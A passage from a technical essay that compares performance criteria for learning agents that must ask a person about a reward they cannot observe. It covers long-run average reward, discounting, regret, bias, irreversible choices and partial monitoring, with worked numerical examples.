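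Venel and Ziliotto describe an agent that looks almost perfect in expectation. It divides time into blocks, and a block that begins at step n ends at about step n². At the start of each block it chooses at random whether to earn 1 or 0 at every step of the block. If the probability of a bad block is 1%, the expected average soon reaches 0.99 and stays there. But almost every run contains infinitely many bad blocks, and a late bad block is long enough to bring the average close to 0. The pathwise value is therefore 0. In practice nobody would see this, because the first bad block is on average the hundredth, which begins at a step whose number has about 2 × 10²⁹ digits. The agent with the coin, by contrast, shows its weakness within a few thousand steps.

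Two similar definitions also differ in the order of operations. Dong and colleagues take the lower limit of the expected average given the environment, whereas Jeon and Van Roy average over everything unknown before taking the lower limit. Suppose that a person wants either arm 1 or arm 2, with equal probability, and that pulling the wanted arm earns 1 and the other arm 0. An agent that never asks which arm the person wants alternates between them in factorial phases. It scores 1/2 by Jeon and Van Roy's definition, because it pulls the wanted arm with probability 1/2 at each step. If the person's preference counts as part of the environment, the agent scores 0 by Dong and colleagues' definition, whichever arm the person wants. An agent that always pulls arm 1 also scores 1/2 by Jeon and Van Roy's definition, but it earns 1 at every step if the person wants arm 1.

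The choice makes little difference to what can be achieved. Venel and Ziliotto prove that a partially observable MDP with finitely many states has, for every ε > 0, a deterministic policy that comes within ε of the best long-run value, even by the pathwise criterion. The decision maker in their model never observes the payoff, and we can treat φ and θ as a hidden state that never changes, so the theorem covers bandit alignment problems in which φ and θ have finitely many possible values. It does not cover the uniform priors of the two-arm problem, but the agent with the sparse lists does equally well there by both criteria, because its average reward converges to the mean reward of the better arm in almost every run.

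### Discounted reward

Another way to value an endless stream of rewards is to discount it, as Freedman and colleagues do in the hidden-utility bandit. The reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average, because the weights then sum to 1. With γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps carry about half the weight. As γ tends to 1, the weight spreads over longer periods, so one might expect the discounted average to approach the long-run average.

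It does if either of them converges. For bounded rewards, Bishop and colleagues cite the general ordering

lower limit of running averages ≤ lower limit of discounted averages ≤ upper limit of discounted averages ≤ upper limit of running averages,

where the discounted limits are taken as γ tends to 1. If the running averages converge, the outer terms are equal, so the discounted averages converge to the same number. The Hardy–Littlewood theorem supplies the converse.

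If neither average converges, the two criteria can disagree. On the doubling schedule, the running average swings between 1/3 and 2/3, while the discounted average varies only between about 0.497 and 0.503 as γ approaches 1. The running average counts every step up to T in full and none after it, so it depends heavily on where T falls within a phase. Discount weights fade gradually and cover several phases at once, which smooths out the swings. Factorial phases grow too fast for this smoothing to work, and the discounted average then has the same lower and upper limits as the running average, 0 and 1. Bishop and colleagues also construct a schedule on which the lower limit is 1/2 for the running average and 3/4 for the discounted average, so discounting can make an agent look better than its guarantee.

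In a finite MDP, every stationary policy has a long-run average reward, and the policy's discounted average converges to it as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a stronger connection due to David Blackwell. In every finite MDP, some policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, and this *Blackwell optimal* policy also has the highest long-run average reward. In the shop, a careful step costs 0.5 now and adds 0.8 to the expected takings at the next step, so constant care is optimal whenever 0.8γ exceeds 0.5, which means for every γ above 0.625.

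Infinite state spaces require further conditions. The standard method solves the discounted problem and then lets γ tend to 1. To justify taking this limit, researchers have usually assumed that costs and transition probabilities vary continuously and that the sets of available actions are compact. Yu replaces these assumptions with a bound on the transition probabilities for selected actions in each state, but keeps conditions on how the discounted values behave as γ approaches 1.

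Hutter studies a different limit, in which the discount weights stay fixed and the starting point moves into the future. He proves that when the weights never increase and have a finite sum, this discounted value and the running average have the same limit if both converge. Either can converge without the other. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the running average tends to 1/2, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted value of the future keeps alternating between about 0.53 and 0.47.

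A fixed γ below 1 also limits how much learning is worthwhile for an agent. Hutter notes that in ordinary bandits, the optimal Bayesian agent can then get stuck on an inferior arm forever. In the two-arm alignment problem, a query that revealed all four parameters would reduce reward by 3/2 at once and raise it by 5/54 at every later step, so asking is worthwhile only if γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 16.2. An agent with a discount factor below about 0.942 would never ask, although asking once would raise its long-run average reward from 1/2 to 16/27.

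## When the two criteria agree and when they part

Jeon and Van Roy state without proof that minimising regret as T → ∞ also maximises the long-run average reward. A few lines of algebra are enough to check this, and they also show that maximising the average reward guarantees much less about regret.

### The identity

Write V for E[R*], the informed optimum's expected reward per step, and A(T) for the agent's running average at T. Regret at T is TV minus the agent's expected total, and the expected total is T·A(T). Dividing by T gives

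A(T) = V − Regret(T)/T

at every horizon. Now let u be the upper limit of Regret(T)/T, and take any small ε > 0. From some step onwards, regret per step stays below u + ε, so the running average stays above V − u − ε. Regret per step also exceeds u − ε infinitely often, and each time it does, the running average is below V − u + ε. The lower limit of the running average is therefore V − u:

long-run average reward = E[R*] − limsup Regret(T)/T.

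The proof requires only that rewards be bounded, which keeps every term finite, and that the benchmark be the same at every step. In the two-arm problem, the benchmark is 16/27 and an agent that never asks has a regret of 5/54 per step, so its long-run average reward is 16/27 − 5/54 = 1/2. On the doubling schedule, the benchmark is 1 and regret per step varies between 1/3 and 2/3. Subtracting the higher value gives a long-run average of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

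Dong and colleagues use the long-run average reward of a reference policy as their benchmark. This is also a fixed number once the environment is given, so the identity holds in each environment separately. If the reference policy is poor, the upper limit of regret per step can be negative, which means the agent's long-run average is higher than the reference policy's.

This can't happen in the bandit alignment problem. Given φ and θ, no action has a higher mean reward than R*, so the expected loss at each step is zero or more. Regret is therefore never negative and never falls as T grows, and no agent's long-run average exceeds E[R*]. An agent's average equals E[R*] exactly when the upper limit of its regret per step is zero. Because regret is never negative, this is the same as regret being sublinear.

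So if at least one agent can reach the benchmark, the agents with the best long-run average are exactly those with sublinear regret. The two-arm problem has an agent that reaches it, the one that queries and pulls at increasingly sparse steps. In other problems there may be no such agent, for example because the person's answers are unrelated to θ. The best achievable average can then be below the benchmark, in which case an agent that achieves that average has linear regret.

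Because of the identity, we can also use a regret bound to prove results about long-run average reward. Jeon and Van Roy bound the regret of one agent by roughly T^(3/4). Since T^(3/4)/T tends to zero, this agent also achieves the best possible long-run average. They therefore need no separate argument for the goal they set at the outset.

### What an upper limit would require

The upper limit of the running average is E[R*] minus the *lower* limit of regret per step, by the same proof with the two limits exchanged. An agent can therefore have an optimal upper limit even if its regret is small compared with T only at rare horizons.

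The factorial agent does this. At the end of phase 9, after 409,113 steps, its regret is 368,047, or 0.90 per step. It earns the full reward throughout phase 10, which adds no regret but recovers none of the earlier loss. Regret per step falls to 0.09 only because the same total is now divided by 4,037,913 steps. The agent is idle in the next phase, which brings regret per step back up to 0.92.

Regret per step can tend to zero along a sequence of horizons but not across all horizons only if the ratios between successive horizons in the sequence are unbounded. Suppose that regret per step is at most δ at horizon 2T. Because regret never falls, it is at most 2Tδ at every horizon between T and 2T, so regret per step there is at most 2δ. If regret per step tends to zero along the horizons 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it therefore tends to zero across all horizons, so it is enough to calculate an agent's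 regret at the powers of two.

### Jeon and Van Roy's sentence

The agent with the least regret may differ from one horizon to the next, so "minimising regret as T → ∞" needs an interpretation. A natural one is that, for any other agent, there is a horizon after which the minimising agent's regret is no larger than the other's. The sentence is true under this interpretation, because dividing both regrets by T and taking upper limits preserves the inequality, and the identity then implies that the minimising agent's long-run average reward is at least as high as the other's.

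The converse is false, because maximising the long-run average guarantees only that regret is sublinear, not that it is minimal or even moderate. If any agent with sublinear regret in the two-arm problem also inserts a useless query at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and ignores the answers, each of these queries adds about 1.59 to its regret. The first million steps contain 1,000 of them, so they add about 1,590, and the addition keeps growing in proportion to √T. Regret is still sublinear, so the long-run average is still 16/27.

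### Losses that leave the average unchanged

Suppose an agent in the two-arm problem starts by asking a million questions about arm 1 and then does as well as the informed optimum. The questions lose about 1.59 million in reward relative to that optimum. The agent's running average is −1 after a million steps and takes about 160 million steps to come within 0.01 of the benchmark. Its long-run average is 16/27, the same as it would be without the unnecessary questions.

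An agent can also keep losing reward forever without lowering its long-run average. After a trillion steps, an agent with a regret of ln T has lost about 28 units of reward, and an agent with a regret of T/ln T has lost about 36 billion. Both have sublinear regret, so both have the best possible long-run average.

Operations researchers found this problem long ago in processes whose rules the decision maker knows. Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, call the long-run average "underselective" because many policies may share the highest value. They describe a warehouse manager who reorders whenever the stock falls below one level and fills it up to another, with both levels chosen to minimize long-run average cost. The manager could order in any way for any finite time before adopting this rule, and the average would still be optimal.

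The classical repair is to compare the policies that have the best average by a second quantity, their *bias*. When a stationary policy has the same average reward g from every state, its expected total over T steps is roughly gT plus a constant that depends on the starting state s. That constant is the bias b(s). Dai gives the equation that determines it:

b(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s, s′) b(s′) − g,

where r(s) is the expected reward in state s under the policy, P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. The equation fixes the biases only up to a common constant, so one of them can be set to zero.

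In Lewis and Puterman's smallest example, a decision maker in state 1 can choose a reward of either 100 or 1. Both choices lead to state 2, which gives a reward of 1 at every step after that, so the long-run average reward is 1 either way. Setting the bias of state 2 to 0, the bias of state 1 is 100 + 0 − 1 = 99 if the decision maker chooses 100 and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 if it chooses 1. A *bias-optimal* policy has the highest bias among the policies with the best average, so it chooses the reward of 100.

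In the shop with careful and careless service, bias can also measure how past service affects total earnings. Under constant care, the average is 0.5, and we can set the bias after a careful step to zero. The bias after a careless step is then −0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.8, so a shopkeeper who takes over after one careless step will earn 0.8 less in total than one who takes over after a careful step, although their long-run averages are the same.

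Bias does not help compare learning agents in the two-arm alignment problem. An agent with sublinear regret must keep making queries forever, because any finite number of answers leaves some chance that it prefers the worse arm. Each query loses at least 1 unit of reward, so the agent's expected total eventually falls behind 16T/27 by more than any constant. Its bias would therefore be minus infinity, as would the bias of every other agent with the best average reward. To distinguish an agent with regret of order ln T from one with regret of order T/ln T, we have to compare how fast their regret grows.

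### When the horizon is short

At a fixed horizon, the two criteria can rank agents in opposite orders. In the two-arm problem, an agent that is certain to ask needs at least 17 later steps to overtake one that never asks, even if a single answer reveals all four parameters.

A cleverer agent might ask only when a query looks worthwhile. For example, it could pull the arms first and then ask only if one arm nearly always shows the same thing, since the person's preference matters most for such an arm. To cover these agents as well, we can consider the most a first query could be worth.

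Until the agent queries, it expects 1/2 from every pull, whatever the arms have shown. In the best case for querying, both arms always show 1, the agent knows this, and a single query reveals both θ₁ and θ₂ exactly. The agent can then pull the arm with the larger θ from then on. The larger of two independent uniform numbers on [0, 1] has mean 2/3, so the agent expects to gain 1/6 at each later step. The gain is smaller when the arms are less predictable, because their mean rewards are closer to 1/2.

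The query costs 3/2 compared with a pull. At most T − 1 steps remain afterwards, and the net gain from asking is at most

(T − 1)/6 − 3/2.

This is −1/6 at T = 9 and lower at shorter horizons, so for every horizon up to 9, the agent that never asks has less regret than any agent that might ask. But its long-run average reward is 5/54 per step lower than that of the agent with the sparse lists.

The bound reaches zero at T = 10 and gives no information for larger T, but the true turning point must come later because a real answer is only a single 0 or 1. Suppose the agent knows that arm 1 always shows 1 and asks about it once. The answer 1 raises the arm's expected reward by 1/6, to 2/3. The answer 0 lowers it to 1/3, so the agent pulls the other arm and gains nothing. The two answers are equally likely, so the average gain is 1/12 per step, and this one question is worth asking only if more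 than 18 steps follow it.

If a designer knows that the agent will run for nine steps, regret at T = 9 is the right criterion and the long-run average is misleading. The average is informative only if the agent will run long enough for its early losses to become small relative to the total.

### A different agent for each horizon

A family of agents, each built for a known horizon T, may contain none with a good long-run average reward, because regret at T does not depend on what an agent does after T. Given an agent with regret of about √T, one can build a version for each T that copies it for T steps and then asks questions forever. Every version has low regret at its own horizon and a long-run average reward of −1.

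Designers can often build a single good anytime agent out of such a family with the *doubling trick*. The designer divides time into phases of lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At the start of each phase, the agent discards everything it has learned and follows the policy made for a horizon of that phase's length. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) traces the trick to work from 1995.

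Suppose that the policy for n steps has a regret of at most c√n. In the bandit alignment problem, φ and θ stay the same throughout, and the restarted agent begins again from the same prior, so its expected regret in each phase is that of a fresh agent. If horizon T falls in the phase of length 2ᵏ, then T is at least 2ᵏ. Counting that last phase in full, total regret is at most

c(1 + √2 + √4 + … + √2ᵏ) < 3.42c√2ᵏ ≤ 3.42c√T.

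The combined agent's regret per step tends to zero, so by the identity it has the best long-run average reward. Not knowing the horizon increases the regret bound by a factor of about 3.4. Besson and Kaufmann obtain the same factor and find that multiplying the horizon by about 2.62 each time, instead of by 2, reduces it to 3.33.

If the original policies have logarithmic regret, the combined agent's regret is no longer within a constant factor of theirs. A regret of c ln n in each phase adds up to about 132c over the first 20 phases, roughly a million steps, whereas a policy made for the whole period would have a regret of about 14c. Besson and Kaufmann prove that if the horizons grow by a fixed ratio and every policy in the family has a regret of at least c ln n, the combined agent's regret grows at least as fast as (ln T)². The difference does not affect the long-run average reward, since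 (ln T)²/T also tends to zero.

Regret stays logarithmic if the restarts are much rarer. If the agent restarts at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, the logarithm of the horizon doubles from phase to phase. The sum over all phases is then at most twice its last term, so total regret is at most about 4c ln T.

The same schedule can lead to a poor long-run average even with a family whose regret is of order √n. Suppose the policy for n steps opens with √n queries and uses the answers well. At step 65,536 the agent restarts with a policy made for about 4.29 billion steps, which starts by asking 65,536 questions. Even if the agent had matched the informed optimum until then, its running average at step 131,072 would be (16/27 − 1)/2, or about −0.20. This happens again after every restart, so the long-run average is at most −0.20, far below the 1/2 of an agent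 that never asks. Raising each horizon to a power b smaller than 2, instead of squaring it, avoids the problem because regret is then of order T^(b/2), which is sublinear.

Restarting too often also fails. If the agent restarts every 10,000 steps and loses 100 each time, it loses 0.01 per step forever.

| Restart schedule | Policies with regret c√n | Policies with regret c ln n |
|---|---|---|
| Phases of equal length | Linear | Linear |
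| Each phase twice as long as the last | Below 3.42c√T | Order (ln T)² |
| Each restart at the square of the last | Can be linear | At most about 4c ln T |

### Environments with states

A bandit agent can switch to the best arm at any step, but an agent in a Markov decision process may first have to reach the state where good rewards are available. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how long this can take by the *diameter*. For each ordered pair of states, they consider the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter D is the largest of these averages. In the shop, one careful or careless step reaches either state, so D = 1.

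If D is finite, the best long-run average reward ρ is the same from every starting state. If rewards also lie between 0 and 1, the best expected total over T steps is within D of Tρ from any starting state. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (Tuynman and Ortner, 2022) relies on a bound of this order when it uses Tρ in place of the best T-step total in its definition of regret.

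The first part of the proof shows that the starting state changes the best expected T-step total by at most D. Let M be the best expected total from the most favourable starting state, and m the best from the least favourable one. An agent that starts in the least favourable state can reach the most favourable one in at most D steps on average, then follow the best plan from there for the remaining time. It misses at most D of that plan's rewards on average, and each is worth at most 1, so m is at least M − D. This argument comes from Jaksch and colleagues.

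We can divide an endless run into blocks of T steps. An agent that follows the best T-step plan in every block earns at least m per block on average, so ρ is at least m/T. No agent can earn more than M per block on average, so ρ is at most M/T. Tρ and the best T-step total from any starting state therefore both lie between m and M, which differ by at most D.

In the shop example, the best plan for T steps (with T at least 2) is to be careful until the last step and careless on the last. It earns 0.5T + 0.5 after a careful past and 0.5T − 0.3 after a careless one. Both totals differ from Tρ = 0.5T by a constant, and a constant divided by T shrinks to zero as T grows. Regret against Tρ is therefore sublinear exactly when regret against the best T-step total is.

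A large diameter can still matter for a long time. Suppose that work in a village pays 0.5 per step, work in a city pays 1, and the road between them takes 1,000 unpaid steps. The best long-run average is 1, but a villager with fewer than 2,000 steps left should stay, because the higher wage would not make up for the unpaid steps. At T = 2,000, the best total is 1,000, which falls short of Tρ by the full diameter. Like the query in the two-arm problem, the journey gives up reward at first and is worthwhile only over a long horizon.

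The diameter affects learning as well, because an agent that tries a bad action may need up to D steps to get back. For an agent that sees its rewards, Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret stays below

34·D·S·√(A·T·ln(T/δ))

at every T > 1, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. They also show that for any learning agent there are environments in which expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT). The upper bound is sublinear, so in the runs where it holds the agent's average reward reaches ρ. As a guide to finite performance, the bound is very loose. With two states, two actions and a diameter of 1, it guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 per step, with 90% probability, only after about 17.6 million steps.

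### Choices that cannot be undone

The diameter is infinite if the agent can enter a part of the environment that it can't leave. For an agent that knows the environment, an infinite diameter alone does not make the two criteria disagree. Schweitzer and Federgruen (1976), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Undiscounted Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems*, cite Brown's result for every finite Markov decision process: the best T-step total reward minus T times the best long-run average reward from the same starting state stays bounded, although it may oscillate forever.

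For example, suppose an agent must choose permanently between two repeating sequences of rewards, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0. After T steps, both totals are T/2 if T is even, and the higher total is (T + 1)/2 if T is odd. The first sequence has the higher total after one step, the second after three, the first again after five, and so on. There is no horizon after which one choice always has regret at least as low as the other's, so no agent minimises regret as T → ∞ in the sense used above. Both choices have the best long-run average reward, 1/2.

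Irreversible choices are much more damaging when the agent doesn't know the objective. For example, an agent might start in a hall with two doors that lock behind whoever goes through them. Each step earns 1 behind one door, and 0 behind the other or in the hall. The agent doesn't know which door is which and can't find out from inside the hall.

Let p be the probability that the agent has gone through the left door by step T, and q the probability that it has gone through the right one. Until it chooses, it observes the same things under both assignments of the doors, so neither p nor q depends on the assignment. Their sum is at most 1. Going through a door takes one step, so an informed agent earns T − 1. If the good room is on the left, the uninformed agent earns at most p(T − 1) on average, so it falls short by at least (1 − p)(T − 1). If the good room is on the right, it falls short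 by at least (1 − q)(T − 1). The two shortfalls add up to at least T − 1, so at least one of them is at least (T − 1)/2.

No agent has sublinear regret under both assignments. An agent that always takes the left door gets all the reward under one assignment and none under the other, and an agent that tosses a coin gets half in expectation under each. If the assignments are equally likely, every agent that goes through a door at once has a long-run average of 1/2, and no agent can do better. The identity still holds, since 1/2 is the benchmark of 1 minus a regret of 1/2 per step. But the agents with the best average no longer have sublinear regret, because no agent reaches the benchmark.

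Dai calls an environment *irrecoverable* if the best long-run average reward is higher from some states than from others. The definition depends on rewards, not on whether the agent can return to earlier states. Mixing cream into coffee is irreversible, but it does no harm if the result is at least as good. If both rooms gave a reward of 1, the locked doors would not matter either. Dai concludes that sublinear regret cannot be achieved in irrecoverable environments. The door example shows that this also requires the agent not to know which door is better when it chooses, since a reliable sign in the hall would limit the loss to the time spent reading it.

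Now suppose the source of information is unreliable. A person in the hall will say which door is good, but each answer is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and each question earns −1. An agent that knows it has a million steps can ask 63 times and follow the majority, which is wrong with probability at most 0.8⁶³, or about 8 × 10⁻⁷. Compared with the benchmark, the questions lose 126, going through the door loses 1, and the risk of a mistake adds less than 1, so regret is below 130. In general, asking a number of questions proportional to ln T keeps regret proportional to ln T.

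Yet no single agent has sublinear regret on average over the two assignments. An agent that has some chance of staying in the hall forever loses at least 1 per step if it does. An agent that is certain to leave eventually does so after finitely many answers, which could have come from either assignment, so there is some chance that it spends the rest of time in the wrong room. Asking more questions before leaving brings the long-run average as close to 1 as the designer likes, but no agent attains 1. The family of known-horizon agents has logarithmic regret, and no anytime agent matches it. The doubling trick fails because the agent would have to return to the hall for each restart.

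Dai's remedy is to add a *reset*, an action that gives no reward and returns the agent to its initial state. It represents an engineer who puts a robot back on its feet during development. Because such help is expensive, Dai proposes counting resets separately from regret. With a reset, an agent that sees its reward can try the left door, find that it gives none, go back and take the right door, losing three more steps than an informed agent would. An agent that never sees its reward can't discover this mistake itself and must rely on the person in the hall. But it can now reset at the start of each phase and ask again, so the doubling trick works. Its regret is of order (ln T)², its long-run average reward is 1, and it needs about 20 resets in the first million steps.

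## What an agent can learn about a reward it never observes

The agent in the hall did badly because it could not reverse its choice. But an agent that can change its choice at every step can do just as badly if nothing it observes depends on its reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example.

### Two hypotheses and one observation

The example has three states. The starting state gives a reward of 1/2, a good state gives 1 and a bad state gives 0. At every step the agent goes left or right. Under the first hypothesis, going right from any state leads to the good state and going left leads to the bad one. Under the second hypothesis, the directions are swapped. The agent knows this setup, but it receives the same observation at every step, so it never finds out which hypothesis is true.

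Let pₜ be the probability that the agent goes right at step t. As with the two doors, this probability can't depend on which hypothesis is true. Compared with an informed agent, which always moves to the good state, the agent loses 1 − pₜ on average under the first hypothesis and pₜ under the second. These losses add up to 1 at every step, so at least one of the two regrets is T/2 or more, and no policy has sublinear regret under both hypotheses. (Replacing the hidden reward by its expected value of 1/2 would make this regret disappear, but only by lowering the benchmark.)

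The bandit alignment problem includes cases like this. If the person answers 1 half the time whatever they want, queries are useless.

An agent that can't tell two reward functions apart is worse off only if no policy is optimal for both. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem *solvable* if some policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent can't rule out, and *unsolvable* otherwise. In an example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent never sees which, so the problem is unsolvable. The paper also counts every other problem with a permanently invisible reward as unsolvable, which is too strict by the definition above. If the gold had the highest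 possible reward, for example, going up would be optimal whatever lay to the left.

### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

Kosoy attributes the failure to how the example assigns rewards. The good and bad states have different names and rewards, but the agent could never observe any difference between them. Kosoy therefore defines rewards on *instrumental states*. An instrumental state specifies the probability of every observation after every possible course of action. Two states with all the same probabilities count as one instrumental state and must have the same reward, which rules out the example.

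Kosoy also requires the reward function to be continuous and *affine*. This second condition means that if the agent is in state x with probability 0.3 and in state y with probability 0.7, the reward of this mixture is 0.3 times the reward of x plus 0.7 times the reward of y. Without it, the reward could again depend on something unobservable, because no experiment can distinguish a mixture of states from a lottery between them.

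Kosoy proves that for every reward function of this kind, the agent can run an experiment that ends after finitely many steps with probability 1 and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward in the state where the experiment began. Conversely, any such experiment with a bounded result defines a reward function of this kind. In the two-arm alignment problem, a single query is enough. A pull of arm i that shows 1 earns θᵢ, which is also the probability that the person answers 1 when asked about that arm. The answer is therefore an unbiased estimate of that reward, though a very noisy one, since it is always 0 or 1.

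An experiment can also destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips inside a closed box. Levers on the outside move manipulators that shape scrap metal. The machine can open a shutter to see the metal, but this makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruins the shape. To have any paperclips, it must keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned about the levers from earlier inspections.

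Kosoy then bounds the regret of an agent with such a reward. The bound is for discounted reward, scaled so that it is a weighted average per step. As γ approaches 1, the agent's loss per step, averaged over its prior, is at most about

C · [(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))]^(1/3).

Here t is the longest expected duration of the experiment that estimates the reward, D₁ and D₂ measure how varied the possible reward functions are, and C is a constant that Kosoy does not calculate. The quantity τ, which is 0.8 in the shop, is the largest difference in bias between two states under optimal behaviour.

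The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent always sees which state it is in but not its reward. In Kosoy's illustration, a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which metal each ball is made of, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs some. The theorem also requires the estimating experiments to have a bounded expected duration and τ to be finite. τ is infinite in the environments that Dai calls irrecoverable, such as the hall with the locking doors, so the theorem gives no guarantee there.

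If we treat 1/(1 − γ) as the horizon T and ignore the logarithm, the loss per step shrinks like T^(−1/3), so total regret is of order T^(2/3). The corresponding bound for an agent that observes its reward is of order √T. Kosoy's theorem provides a different policy for each γ, and as with a family of agents built for known horizons, these policies do not automatically include a good anytime agent.

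### Partial monitoring

The theory of *partial monitoring*, which predates Kosoy's bound, shows when hiding the reward must raise regret from √T to T^(2/3). Kosoy's bound is an upper bound, so it does not show that this increase is necessary.

A partial monitoring game has two tables, each with a row for every action and a column for every outcome. One table lists the agent's loss (the reward with its sign reversed), and the other lists the signal the agent sees. The agent knows both tables. At each step it chooses an action while the environment chooses an outcome, and it then sees the signal but neither the outcome nor the loss. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by always taking the best single action.

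*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses a spam filter as an example. The filter can label a message or return "don't know", which incurs a loss of c and reveals the correct label.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label as spam | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Label as not spam | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Don't know | c | c | The correct label |

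To choose well between two actions, the agent needs to estimate only the difference between their losses. A game is *globally observable* if the signals are sufficient for this. More precisely, for every two actions a and b there must be numbers w(k, s), one for each action k and signal s, such that

loss(a, o) − loss(b, o) = Σ w(k, signal(k, o))

for every outcome o, where the sum runs over all actions k. In the spam game, let a be "spam" and b be "not spam". The difference is −1 for a spam message and +1 for any other. The equation holds if w is −1 when the third action reveals spam, +1 when it reveals that the message was not spam, and 0 for the two actions that reveal nothing. Without the third action there would be no such numbers, and the filter would be in the same position as the agent in Kosoy's example.

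*Local* observability is stricter. Two actions are *neighbours* if the set of outcome probabilities for which one is best shares a boundary with the set for which the other is best. A game is locally observable if, for every pair of neighbours, the equation holds using only the signals from those two actions and from any others that are also best all along the boundary.

*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) proves that these conditions determine how fast the best possible agent's worst-case regret grows. The proof covers every finite game whose outcomes are random with fixed probabilities. When an opponent picks the outcomes in advance, the proof excludes games with certain actions that are never the only best choice. Lattimore and Szepesvári extended the result to those games.

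| Class | Condition | Worst-case regret, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best for every outcome | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | √T |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T |

No finite game falls between these classes, so none has a worst-case regret of order T^0.6, for example.

The spam game's class depends on c. If a message is spam with probability p, the expected losses are 1 − p for "spam", p for "not spam" and c for "don't know".

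- If c is more than 1/2, one of the two labels is always better than "don't know". The labels are neighbours, with their boundary at p = 1/2, and neither reveals anything. The game is hard.
- If c is above 0 but no more than 1/2, "don't know" is a best action whenever p is between c and 1 − c. The filter can then find out whether a label beats "don't know" by using "don't know", so the game is easy.
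- If c is 0, the filter can answer "don't know" every time and have no regret.

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) distinguishes easy games from hard ones by how much the agent loses to get information, which is little in an easy game and a lot in a hard one. The distinction depends on the loss near a boundary, where the agent most needs information. There, answering "don't know" in the easy spam game loses almost nothing compared with the best label, while in the hard one it loses at least c − 1/2 every time.

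A game can be hard even when every action is useful. Bartók and colleagues consider a seller who sets a price and learns only whether the customer bought. A customer willing to pay at most 1 and another willing to pay at most 2 will both buy at a price of 1 and both refuse at a price of 3. The difference between these customers affects how the prices compare, but the seller can detect it only by trying a price of 2, even when both 1 and 3 would be better.

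The long-run average reward does not distinguish easy games from hard ones, because regret is sublinear in both. Hidden rewards lower the best guaranteed average only in hopeless games. (Even there, sublinear regret is possible against a weaker benchmark.)

### Where T^(2/3) comes from

Suppose an agent must choose between two options whose expected rewards differ by Δ, and it can learn which is better only through queries that each reduce its reward by about 1. After n queries, its estimate of the difference has an error of about 1/√n. The agent therefore needs about 1/Δ² queries to bring the error below Δ and tell the options apart, which reduces its total reward by about 1/Δ². If it doesn't tell them apart, it may choose the worse one and lose ΔT in reward over T steps.

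At T = 1,000,000, the costs for different values of Δ are:

| Δ | Cost of separating the options | Cost of choosing the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If Δ is large, the agent needs only a few queries to identify the better option, and if Δ is small, choosing the worse one loses little reward. The worst case is in between, where 1/Δ² = ΔT. Solving for Δ gives Δ = T^(−1/3), so both terms equal T^(2/3).

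An agent can achieve this rate without knowing Δ by asking roughly T^(2/3) questions and then committing to the option that looks better. It is unlikely to choose the worse option unless Δ is around T^(−1/3) or smaller, and then the mistake adds at most about T^(2/3) to its regret.

In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm loses only Δ, so telling the arms apart adds about 1/Δ to the regret instead of 1/Δ², and the worst-case regret is of order √T. At a million steps, the worst-case regret is about 1,000 for an agent that learns from its pulls and about 10,000 for one that must give up reward to get information.

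Bartók and colleagues prove the lower bound by comparing two environments. In the spam game, the probability of spam is 1/2 + ε in the first and 1/2 − ε in the second. Labelling messages reveals nothing, so an agent that asks far fewer than 1/ε² times behaves almost identically in both. It therefore chooses the wrong label about half the time or more in at least one of them, and loses at least about εT there. With ε proportional to T^(−1/3), the agent loses on the order of T^(2/3) whether or not it asks often enough to tell the environments apart.

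If each query carries a penalty c, balancing c/Δ² against ΔT gives a worst-case regret of c^(1/3)·T^(2/3), so reducing c by a factor of 1,000 reduces this regret only by a factor of 10. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) derives a lower bound with the same dependence on c and T for bandits in which each observation carries a penalty c. With K arms and d separate contexts, the bound is of order (cKd)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

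The boundary between easy and hard games is also less sharp in practice than in the classification. If "don't know" has a loss of 0.501 in the spam game, the game is hard, but near p = 1/2 each use loses only about 0.001 more than a label. If c, the extra loss per query, is 0.001, then c^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is 0.1·T^(2/3), which exceeds √T only after about a million steps. Until then, the filter does about as well as in an easy game.

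If the two options are equally good, an agent that keeps asking until it is sure which is better will never stop, so its regret is linear even though neither label would have been wrong. Bartók and colleagues prevent this by capping the number of purely informative actions up to step t at roughly t^(2/3). They also show that if the outcome probabilities stay away from the boundaries that cause this problem (in the spam game, if p is never close to 1/2), the same algorithm's regret is only of order √T, up to logarithms. The designer doesn't have to tell the algorithm in advance that the environment is easier.

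### The two-arm alignment problem again

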